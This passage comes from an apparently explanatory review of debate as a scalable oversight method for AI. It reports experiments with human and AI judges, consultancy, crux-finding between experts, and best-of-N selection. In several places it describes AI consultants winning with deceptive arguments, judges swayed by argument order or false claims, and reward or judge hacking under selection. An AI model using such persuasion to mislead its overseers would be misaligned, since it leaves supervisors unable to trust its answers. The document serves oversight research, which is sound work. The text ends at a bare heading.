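The judge scored 15.5 points higher with full debate than with consultancy. About two-thirds of that gap came from the consultant's speeches, which lowered the judge's score by 10.6 points, from 0.641 with the bare answer to 0.535. Full debate beat the bare answer by the other 4.9 points. The critic's opening alone beat the bare answer by 6.8 points, so adding the later speeches lowered the score by 1.9 points.

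Elasky and colleagues read the transcripts and found that multi-turn consultancy led judges to wrongly agree with the proposer much more often than either debate or the bare answer did. The consultant defends its answer whether or not it is right, and a judge who hears a second and third defence without any objection may become more confident without learning anything. The 15.5-point gap is smaller on other measures. In this row, debate led multi-turn consultancy by 6.3 points in balanced accuracy and only 2.5 in plain accuracy.

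The next table gives the scores for all eight combinations of models and tasks. The last column is full debate's lead over single-shot consultancy, in points.

| Tasks | Stronger model / judge | Single-shot consultancy | Multi-turn consultancy | Critic's opening only | Full debate | Lead |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 | +18.7 |
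| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 | +15.2 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 | +4.9 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 | −0.4 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 | −5.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 | +17.2 |
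| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 | +0.2 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 | +1.0 |

With a critic present, the later speeches raised the judge's score in four rows and lowered it in four. The change was smaller than two points in every row except the one for the smallest judge on mathematics. That judge's score fell by five points when it read the full debate, so further argument may hurt a very weak judge. Where full debate scored far above single-shot consultancy, the critic's opening alone scored about as far above it.

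The average could change little even if many verdicts changed, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Elasky and colleagues checked for this in the three pairings where debate helped on code or puzzles. The judge reached the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. The two puzzle experiments had only about 120 tasks each, too few to rule out a gain of a few points, but the result for the larger Qwen pair on code comes from 976 problems.

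For this last pair, some verdicts changed for the worse. Elasky and colleagues looked at cases in which both debaters thought a program correct and the judge accepted it after the critic's opening but rejected it after the full debate. The judge tended to invent its own counterexample, often making an arithmetic error, and overrule both debaters. When the researchers removed the instructions that told the judge to be sceptical and construct its own check, the full debate and the critic's opening both scored 0.847.

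The simpler instructions also helped the judge assess a bare answer, which raised the score for single-shot consultancy from 0.661 to 0.746. Full debate's lead over single-shot consultancy therefore fell from 17.2 points to 10.1. With a judge as large as the debaters, the lead was 3.6 points under the original instructions and 5.1 under the simpler ones. Full debate did not score higher than the critic's opening alone in any of these four combinations of judge and instructions.

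Later speeches affected how the weaker judges worked. In a sample of correct verdicts on code, Elasky and colleagues found that the smaller gpt-oss judge and the smallest Qwen judge each ran their own checks about twice as often after a full debate as after the critic's opening alone. Yet the gpt-oss judge's macro-F1 rose by only 1.8 points, and the Qwen judge's fell by 1.3. The extra checks may have been too error-prone to help, or the critic may have had too little to offer these judges.

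Letting the judge ask questions between rounds also seems to add little. In preliminary experiments with the larger Qwen model, Elasky and colleagues found no significant effect on accuracy.

### Disputes that may need more rounds

These results don't contradict the theory, because the tasks may have left little for later rounds to add. If a program fails on a small input, the critic can name that input in its opening response and the judge can test it immediately. In terms of the formula, the dispute ends after one statement and one reply. If the judge can't follow the test, another speech is likely to repeat the point or dispute it, and the judge may still be unable to trace the program.

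Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a dispute that needs several turns. A model submits a large set of changes to a company's software, and a reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The model traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The reviewer disputes one step, which calls a library (a package of code written by others), and says the library doesn't behave as the model claims. The model cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge can look up the version number without understanding the rest of the software, but would not have known to do so after the reviewer's first objection.

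None of the four-format experiments used tasks of this size. Elasky and colleagues also left critics free to agree, so they did not test false objections from dishonest critics. Letting the proposer answer would probably help more if critics often raised such objections. For finished models doing short tasks with cooperative critics, though, it is fairly clear that one critique gives the judge nearly all of the benefit and uses fewer resources than a full debate. These experiments leave open whether later speeches are useful when developers train models on the verdicts.

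### Experts who can change their minds

Later rounds can have a much larger effect if the experts are allowed to abandon their answers. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two expert models look for the crux of their disagreement, meaning the disputed premise, step or smaller question behind it. In each turn, both models identified a crux, reconsidered their confidence and chose whether to keep their own answer or adopt the other's. They stopped when they agreed or after five turns, and a weaker model, acting as judge, then gave the final answer. Judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a five-round debate in which the same experts had to defend their original answers.

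The experiment used 620 multiple-choice questions from three difficult collections, GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. On every question, one of the two experts had initially chosen the right answer and the other had not. One pair of experts was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were much weaker and answered only 19.6% of the questions correctly on their own. Picking at random between the experts' two answers would have scored 50%, and after the debates these judges did no better than that at telling which expert was right.

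Much of the crux search's 12.9-point lead over debate reflects how badly debate did. Judges scored 57.0% when they read five turns of argument from each expert, written without seeing the other expert's case. They scored 7.8 points lower with five rounds of debate and 5.1 points higher with the search for a crux. For GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the independent arguments beat both interactive formats on average.

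The judges also had very little effect on the result. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. The 62.1% therefore mainly measures how often two strong models settle on the truth. Always trusting the stronger expert in each pair would have scored 64.6%, although a supervisor might not know which expert was stronger.

The discussions still did better than simple deference in some settings. Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison on a smaller sample in which each expert was initially right about half the time. Accuracy after the search for a crux ranged from 60% to 77% on GPQA and SuperGPQA, so the models moved towards the right answer more often than away from it. On Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest collection, accuracy ranged from 34% to 52%. GPT-4o was especially likely to change its answer. Across the main experiment,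 it switched to the other expert's answer in 86% of its recorded choices, and in 36% it gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

The advantage over debate also depended on having a weak judge. When Jiang and colleagues compared judges of different strength for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the search for a crux beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judge but trailed it by about three points with the stronger ones. Stronger judges could apparently learn from disagreements that the experts would otherwise have settled between themselves. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the experts are generally honest. If both experts agreed on a false answer, a judge who accepts nearly every consensus would accept it.

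## People and weaker AI models as judges

The judges in the recent experiments on code, puzzles and mathematics were AI models. Models are cheap and quick, and Kenton and colleagues used them in 2024 as stand-ins for people. But a model's training data may have included the answer, and a person may start with a firm opinion. The 2023 story debates avoided both problems. Michael and colleagues pointed out that their judges began with no strong opinion, so the experiment couldn't show how well debate works when judges are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

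In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported experiments in which people and AI models judged debates about the same 100 questions. Each judge chose an answer before and after hearing the arguments.

### A debate about Concorde

Carro and colleagues wrote ten pairs of statements on each of ten scientific developments that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion, images of black holes and mirror-image biological molecules. One statement in each pair was true, and the other was false but about as long and detailed. Each topic also had a broader true belief and a broader false one. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it merely funded research into supersonic travel. Someone who holds the broader false belief that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft is more likely to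 accept the false statement.

Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the consultant. Each speaker had three turns of up to 100 words to defend an assigned statement, arguing from the broader belief that went with it. In the debate about the 1970s, one debater pointed out that the supersonic airliner Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other replied that research had shown supersonic travel wasn't viable, and that nobody can ban what doesn't exist. The debaters had no verified quotations to offer, and the researchers told participants not to look anything up, so a judge who had never heard of Concorde had to decide which debater to believe.

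The researchers recruited participants online and kept 507 after excluding people who rushed or failed an attention check. Each person judged a single debate or consultancy, and those in consultancy could question the consultant between turns.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Right beforehand | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right afterwards | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
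| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Average confidence beforehand (out of 100) | 58 | 57 |
| Average confidence afterwards | 68 | 73 |

The gain after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028, corrected for multiple tests), and the small drop after consultancy was not. This doesn't establish that debate is better than consultancy, because Carro and colleagues compared each group with its own starting point and report no direct test between the protocols for human judges. The final scores are only 9 points apart, and a simple test on the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.25. The changes in accuracy differ by 19 points, for which a similar test gives about 0.03. But that comparison favors debate, because its group happened to start 10 points lower and had more wrong answers to correct.

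Splitting the judges by their initial answer avoids this problem. Among people who started with the wrong answer, 35% switched to the right one after a debate and 41% after consultancy. Among people who started with the right answer, 11% abandoned it after a debate and 44% after consultancy. Debate's advantage therefore came from misleading fewer people who had been right, and it was no better at correcting people who had been wrong. One would expect this if people tend to believe a lone advocate, whichever statement the advocate defends. Consultancy also left people more confident but no more accurate.

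Two other groups in the study give a better estimate of how much debate helped. They also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with others. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in the group of 127 people and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the group of 105. Neither rise was significant on its own after correction. Across all three groups combined, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 people changing to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one, an imbalance that chance would very rarely produce.

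Debate helped these judges, but by about 10 points rather than 16. Its lead over consultancy remains uncertain because only 80 people questioned a consultant. Even when all 324 debate judges are included, the p-value for the difference in final accuracy is about 0.11.

Verdicts that are right 59% of the time would also be a weak training signal. A developer who used them as rewards would reward the debater defending the falsehood 41% of the time. Filtering the verdicts by the judges' confidence could help. Among people who had read a debate, those who reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they gave only 28% of the answers.

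Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic, and 58.4% were right. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions. The result is also compatible with guessing, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 67%.

### Judges that already know the answer

Eight AI models also judged the debates. The table shows how often they chose the true statement when the researchers had not assigned them a belief.

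| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 0.17 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 0.48 |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss after debate are statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model that also judged consultancies, and its score fell after those too, from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = 0.041). Its final scores after debate and consultancy were too close to distinguish.

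In Carro and colleagues' *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the human judges started at chance, while the models had probably seen most of the facts in training. A judge that is right 93% of the time has few mistakes left to correct. With or without a debate, the larger models labelled these questions more accurately than the people did. Claude Sonnet 4 was right far more often than the people even after debate lowered its accuracy.

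Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. This would explain why Khan and colleagues' model judges, who could not see the story, gained so much more. It also agrees with Elasky and colleagues' finding that a critic adds little when it can't assess answers better than the judge can.

They also suggest, more tentatively, that debate works best when the gap in ability between debater and judge is neither very small nor very large. On this account, Claude Sonnet 4 was too close to the debaters to benefit, and the small open models were too weak to assess the debaters' arguments. GPT-5.2 is hard to fit into this account because it is newer and stronger than Claude Sonnet 4. It should have been even closer to the debaters, yet it was the one that gained.

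The small models also lost accuracy because the order of the arguments swayed them. Each debate appeared twice, once with the case for the true statement first and once with it second. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the true case came first and 42.4% when it came second, so it beat its unaided score in one order and fell far below it in the other. Gemma scored 67.7% and 27.3%, both below its unaided score. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect when tested with assigned beliefs. Khan and colleagues had seen similar shifts in accuracy when the answers swapped places, especially with weaker judges such as GPT-3.5, and had averaged over both orders. Averaging stops the order from favouring one answer overall, but a judge that favours the first speaker still gets many individual debates wrong.

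### Beliefs that come from a prompt

Carro and colleagues instructed each judge model to hold either the true or the false broader belief about a topic, so that some judges would start out wrong. The figures below are accuracies before and after.

| Judge and protocol | Given the true belief | Given the false belief |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 92.0% → 75.0% | 11.0% → 21.0% |
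| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o, debate | 89.9% → 95.0% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

Debate made GPT-5.2 side with its assigned belief more often, whether the belief was true or false. Claude Sonnet 4 shifted in the same direction, but the changes could be due to chance. Average accuracy barely changed for either model because gains when the assigned belief was true offset losses when it was false. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro became more accurate in both conditions, so debate does not always entrench AI judges in their assigned beliefs.

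The design of the debates may explain some of the entrenchment. Before the debate, a judge told that supersonic aircraft don't exist might still choose the statement about a ban on supersonic flights, either from its own knowledge or because it missed the contradiction. The debaters then argued explicitly from the two broader beliefs, which showed the judge which statement matched its instructions. In consultancy, a judge sometimes heard only the case against its belief, and Claude Sonnet 4 often deferred to the consultant, whether or not the consultant's side was true.

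We probably can't learn much about human conviction from a belief assigned in this way. The instructions told the judge to rely only on its assigned belief and the arguments, not its general knowledge, but allowed it to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a judge may find these instructions contradictory, and that some of the results may reflect how it resolved the contradiction. Among people who really held the false belief, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% in the main debate group. That change was not significant by itself (p = 0.163), and accuracy remained below the 50% expected by chance.

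People who were surer of their answer after a debate were more often right. In panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, however, agreeing with the assigned belief raised a judge's confidence by about 10 points, while being right raised it by only 3.5. A supervisor could therefore use confidence to filter the human verdicts, but filtering these AI judges' verdicts the same way would keep many mistakes.

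### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. They formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate and took each group's majority vote as its verdict. The groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised the final figure to 65.3%, or two more groups. Majority voting alone would produce most of the advantage over a single judge, since three people who are each right 59% of the time and err independently have a correct majority 63% of the time.

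Discussing a debate didn't help people judge it. In one experiment, groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another, each person discussed the debate with two AI models, one arguing for each statement, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

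For AI judges, the make-up of the panel mattered more than its size. Voting did not significantly improve the accuracy of panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies with assigned beliefs, and seven copies did no better than three. Copies that hold the same false belief tend to make the same mistake, so adding more of them does not correct it. When the researchers required three copies to agree, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022), mainly because panels with a correct majority sometimes abandoned the correct answer during discussion or failed to agree.

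Panels of seven judges drawn from five different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion (p = 0.006). The judges also had different demographic personas, so the experiment can't separate the effect of mixing models from that of the personas.

### People with strong opinions

The people in these experiments had only weak prior beliefs. Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics partly to ensure this, and the debate judges' average confidence beforehand was 58 out of 100. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested a harder case, using factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. They recruited judges with mainstream or sceptical views, who assessed claims with either two AI advisers arguing opposite sides or a single AI adviser.

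According to Carro and colleagues, debate outperformed consultancy in this earlier study, but human judges gained less from it than those in the Carro experiment. The earlier judges also started from higher accuracy and had less room to improve, so their smaller gains don't show that strong beliefs weaken the effect of debate.

Results differ for AI judges with assigned views. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, these judges were more accurate than both people and AI judges without a persona, whereas Carro and colleagues' judges ended up about as accurate as people. Carro and colleagues suspect that the difference depends on how far an assigned belief overrides the model's knowledge. If so, differently worded prompts can produce quite different "sceptical judges", and researchers would need to compare them with real sceptics before drawing conclusions about people.

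Both studies also needed questions with known answers. The beliefs people defend most strongly are often political or ethical, and researchers may have no agreed answers to score verdicts against. Debate could change minds on these questions without anyone being able to tell whether judgement had improved.

### Trusting the model's own answer

Judges who have no opinion on a topic, such as supersonic aircraft, may still have an opinion about how reliable the AI is. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied people who knew that the model they were checking was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

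Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, so neither group was more accurate than GPT-4.

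People's own research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Several said they had found nothing to contradict it. One wrote that there was no choice but to lean towards the AI's answer, since the AI was usually correct. When GPT-4 got an item wrong, experts thought that only 39% of the questions it suggested were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Researching a mistaken model's suggested questions may well make a person more confident in its wrong answer.

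An opponent might have pointed out the flaw, and a smaller experiment by the same team offers some support for this. The 192 participants chatted with a model before answering difficult questions, and half of them first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, the others 69%, and the model alone 75%. In a longer version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues report that the arguments improved accuracy on questions the model got wrong but gave no overall advantage. Kenton and colleagues had found a similar trade-off with AI judges in open debate.

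Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment in which Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a model did better than people alone or the model alone. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages (4.5 on average, compared with 5.6), and those who sent none did best. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. The pattern could also arise because harder questions lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. But if their explanation is right, the advantage would shrink as models improve, because people would less often know something the model didn't.

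The human results in favour of debate may not show that it beats open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which side to argue. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy with a frontier model. Carro and colleagues' experiment doesn't supply one, since they assigned the consultant its side. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model than their debaters, chose the true statement about 85% of the time without reading any arguments. Anyone who had asked it and accepted its answer would have done far better than the people who read debates, who were right 59% of the time. Accepting a model's answer isn't oversight, but a protocol would have to raise people's accuracy well above 59% to be more useful than an honest model's plain answer.

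Recchia and colleagues did not test debate over several turns. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026), which Recchia co-authored, studies debate itself.

### AI judges as stand-ins for people

Experiments with AI judges directly test the kind of judge used in RLAIF. A judge like Gemma-3-4B, which was swayed by the order of the speeches, would reward the wrong behaviour in training however well the debaters argued. Studies with models can also be much larger than studies with people. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 verdicts from models but only 507 from people, and with 80 people in consultancy, they could not have detected a modest difference between the protocols.

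These experiments are better at revealing how human judges might fail than at measuring how much debate would help them. If a weak model repeats a critic's claim instead of checking it, researchers have a reason to look for the same habit in people. The size of debate's benefit transfers less well. In Khan and colleagues' story experiments, debate's lead over consultancy was more than twice as large with model judges as with people. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, it was about 2 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 9 or 10 with people. AI judges therefore don't bias the estimate in a consistent direction that researchers could correct for.

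Kenton and colleagues raised a related problem with their 2026 training experiments. The judge and the model in training had similar architectures and training data, but a person supervising a superhuman system might not share the models' blind spots and might fail in quite different ways.

The human experiments also differ from real supervision. Carro and colleagues' judges were untrained members of the public who each read at most 600 words and could not check claims. A company could employ specialists who judge debates every day and can use search tools and run code. Elasky and colleagues used only AI judges in their experiments on code, mathematics and puzzles. A programmer who understands an objection that a small model misreads might gain more from a critique than those judges did, and perhaps also from the proposer's reply.

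## Choosing the most persuasive arguments without training

Most of the AI experts described so far gave the judge the first argument they wrote. A model trained to win debates would learn which arguments succeed with its judge, which could raise or lower the accuracy of the judge's verdicts. Researchers can get an early indication of which effect to expect by sampling several arguments from a model without this training and keeping the one the judge scores highest. This method, called best-of-N, takes much less compute than a training run.

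### How selection approximates training

Like reinforcement learning, best-of-N makes high-reward outputs more likely, but it does so by discarding the others. Suppose a model writes 50 versions of the room program and a judge ranks them from 1 (the lowest score) to 50 (the highest). Best-of-10 draws ten of them at random, allowing repeats, and keeps the highest-ranked. For a pool of N outputs and n draws, the chance of keeping the output with rank r is

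P(r) = (r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above r. The second is the chance that every draw ranks below r, in which case the method would keep something worse. With N = 50 and n = 10, best-of-10 picks the top program about 18% of the time (1 − 0.98^10), compared with 2% for a single draw. It picks one of the top five 65% of the time.

This formula lets researchers vary the strength of selection without generating anything new. Once they know which of the 50 programs work, they can add up the working programs' chances of being selected to get the accuracy of best-of-10 or best-of-20. If half the programs work, a single draw is right 50% of the time. But if the five programs the judge scores highest have confident comments and all contain the back-to-back bug, best-of-10 can be right at most 35% of the time. The average score the judge gives goes up while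 accuracy goes down, so reward hacking can appear without any training.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning. They treated the scores of one large reward model as the truth and trained smaller, less accurate reward models to imitate it. When they optimised a language model against a small reward model, the true score rose at first and later fell, whichever method they used. For best-of-n, the true score R followed the curve

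R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the original model's. The constant α reflects the early gain, and β reflects how quickly the reward model's errors undo it. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β), and optimising beyond that point lowers it. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to 60,000.

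Best-of-n stays close to the original model. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites a result that the KL divergence from that model is at most ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for n = 10 and only 5.9 for n = 1,000. Reinforcement learning can move much further because each step starts from the model that the previous step produced.

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that in a simplified setting, best-of-N approaches the result of reinforcement learning with a limit on KL divergence. The match was looser in experiments by Gao and colleagues, where reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence to have the same effect and reached a higher peak in the true score. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the true score against the score being optimised. Best-of-N is therefore a better guide to whether accuracy will rise or fall as a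 model learns to satisfy its judge than to the accuracy a trained model would reach.

### Persuasive debaters and persuasive consultants

In 2024, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* used best-of-N to test whether more persuasive experts help or mislead a judge who cannot see the story. An expert wrote several versions of each speech. A selector model, also without access to the story, read each version beside a placeholder for the opponent's speech: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong." It kept the version that led it to give the expert's answer the highest probability. In the debate about Gorb, for example, it gave the expert's answer a probability of 99.98% with one version and 95% with another. Using a placeholder kept the amount of computation low, but the procedure did not test how well an argument would hold up against a real reply.

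Khan and colleagues created 20 debaters from four language models by varying the number of samples and, in some cases, having the model revise its speech after criticism. The debaters competed with one another and received Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. These ratings depend only on who wins, so developers could calculate them without knowing the right answers. The researchers then had copies of the same debater argue against each other on 400 new questions. Judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings, because persuasive debaters had a larger advantage when defending the right answer.

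In consultancy, judges instead became less accurate as the researchers selected more strongly for persuasiveness, and consultants defending wrong answers gained more than those defending right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' training had already made them good at arguing for the truth, so selection mostly helped them find better deceptive arguments.

The judge's credulity, which Michael pointed out, could also explain much of this decline. The judge already accepted most of the consultants' answers, right or wrong, so their win rate could rise by only about 6 points when they were right and 14 when they were wrong. Accuracy has to approach 50% as that win rate approaches 100%. Arnesen and colleagues later used a better-calibrated judge and trained models, and found that accuracy still rose with debaters' skill but had no clear relationship with consultants' skill.

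The trend in debate is more informative, although best-of-N only partly caused it. The choice of language model affected persuasiveness more than the selection method did, so the correlation partly reflects GPT-4 Turbo being a better debater than older models. Gains levelled off after 16 samples, but Khan and colleagues also made the sampling more random at 32, which may have lowered the quality of the arguments. Accuracy improved less when a model other than the judge selected the arguments.

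Human judges were also less accurate with two lower-rated debaters, based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, than with GPT-4 debaters. But their accuracy was about the same with both of the weaker debaters, even though the ratings of those two differed by 139 points, so ratings from AI judges are an imperfect guide to what persuades people.

Best-of-N selection may have favoured the truth here partly because the AI judge could rely on verified quotations. Debaters using best-of-N quoted more verified text, and the story usually contained better evidence for the right answer. The judge also preferred longer arguments even when they were worse, so Khan and colleagues rejected speeches shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. Without these limits, best-of-N would probably have selected for length as well as evidence.

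### Better speeches about the same answer

Elasky and Nakasako applied selection to tasks where the judge could see everything. In their February 2026 experiments, the models wrote four versions of each speech and kept the highest-scoring one, while the proposed answers stayed the same. The table shows judge accuracy on ARC-AGI puzzles for the GPT-5 models, with one proposer and, in debate, one critic.

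| Protocol | One version of each speech | Best of four |
|---|---:|---:|
| Debate | 72.6% | 80.1% |
| Consultancy | 78.0% | 75.0% |

Selection helped debate 10.5 points more than it helped consultancy (p < 0.001). For the Qwen models, the difference was 8.8 points. On programming problems, selection slightly favoured consultancy, by 1.9 points for the GPT-5 models and 2.3 for Qwen. None of the four comparisons with two proposers showed a significant difference.

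On the puzzles, selecting debate speeches lowered the GPT-5 judge's false positive rate, the rate at which it accepts wrong answers, by 14.7 points. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that debate speeches vary more in quality than a consultant's speeches, so selecting among them has a larger effect. They note that the models already solved most of the programming problems, which left little room for either protocol to improve. The programming dataset also has faulty labels, which is another reason to give the puzzle results more weight.

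The gain on puzzles is weaker evidence for using debate. Debate with selection beat consultancy with selection by 5.1 points, but it beat ordinary consultancy by only 2.1. Judges who saw only the proposed answer did about as well as judges using the best of these protocols. Because the answers never changed, the experiment could not show whether selecting for success in debate would make a model's answers more accurate.

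### Selecting answers that survive criticism

In 2026, researchers at Arcadia Alignment addressed that issue by selecting the answers as well as the speeches. For each question, a model wrote 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge then scored the resulting debates. The researchers mainly measured proposer accuracy.

They calculated this by working backwards from the end of the debate. For each critique, they ranked the rebuttals by the judge's score and used the best-of-N formula to find the expected score after selection. They then ranked each answer's critiques in the opposite direction, because critics try to lower the score, and calculated the answer's expected score after that selection. Finally, they ranked the 50 answers by these expected scores and applied the formula again. Each stage has its own setting, so the researchers could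 select strongly among answers without selecting among critiques or rebuttals.

This can change the outcome. Suppose the pool has two room programs and three critiques of each. Each number is the judge's estimate of the probability that the program is correct.

| Program | No critique | Critique 1 | Critique 2 | Critique 3 | Average with critique | Lowest with critique |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
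| Contains the bug | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Works | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Without a critic, the judge prefers the faulty program. Only the third critique mentions back-to-back meetings, but that is enough to bring the faulty program's average below the working one's. The critic helps even though it also attacks the working program, because selection depends on the programs' relative ranking. Choosing the strongest critique of each program widens the gap but doesn't change which program is selected.

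In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the answers, critiques and rebuttals, and a Qwen3.6-35B model was the judge. The 28 questions were competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems from miniF2F to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet answered correctly in 5% to 60% of attempts, so that accuracy had room to rise. Unlike the critics in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, these critics had to argue that the answer was wrong even when it was right.

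On the ten LiveCodeBench questions, selecting programs by the judge's score alone had led to the reward hacking described earlier. Adding a critic reduced the proposer's win rate and made the selected programs more accurate. The critic also counteracted judge hacking on the Lean proofs. Even without a critic, selecting by the judge's score raised accuracy by about 20 points on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

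Adding a rebuttal further improved accuracy on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI but lowered it on Lean. Later speeches had almost no effect in the experiments with four formats, where critics were free to agree. The rebuttal may have helped more here because Arcadia's critics attacked every answer, which gave the proposer many false objections to correct. A rebuttal can also change which of 50 answers ranks first without changing whether the judge would accept any particular one.

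On Lean, the rebuttal raised the proposer's win rate as its accuracy fell, so the judge apparently believed bad defences. A proof can fail because a theorem in Lean's library differs slightly from the version the proposer remembers. The judge could not run the proof or look up the theorem, so it may have had trouble rejecting a confident false statement about the library.

These patterns were broadly similar with other models as debaters and judges. They also held on 30 randomly selected questions that Sonnet got right only some of the time, although rebuttals helped more on ARC-AGI in that set.

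### More thinking as an alternative

A critic and a rebuttal add a lot of text, so the researchers checked whether Sonnet could do as well by thinking for longer before answering. They gave it a thinking budget equal to the length of the longest combined critique and rebuttal. Its answers improved on all three tasks, but debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI, while longer thinking did better on Lean.

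This control matches the length of one debate but not the cost of the whole procedure. Scoring a single answer with the full set of critiques and rebuttals took more than 1,000 additional speeches, and each question took about 52,500 model calls in all. Generating the text with Sonnet cost about $500 per question, while judging it cost about $3. The control makes it unlikely that debate won merely because the models had more text to work through, but a developer with the same budget could also have generated many more long answers.

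The judge's lack of reasoning may also have made the critic look more useful. In the main experiment, the judge replied with a single "yes" or "no", and the researchers used the relative probabilities of those two words as its score. On LiveCodeBench, they also let the judge reason step by step, sampling eight verdicts for each debate. Results with a critic barely changed, but accuracy without one rose, which reduced debate's advantage without eliminating it.

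### Whether stronger critiques help

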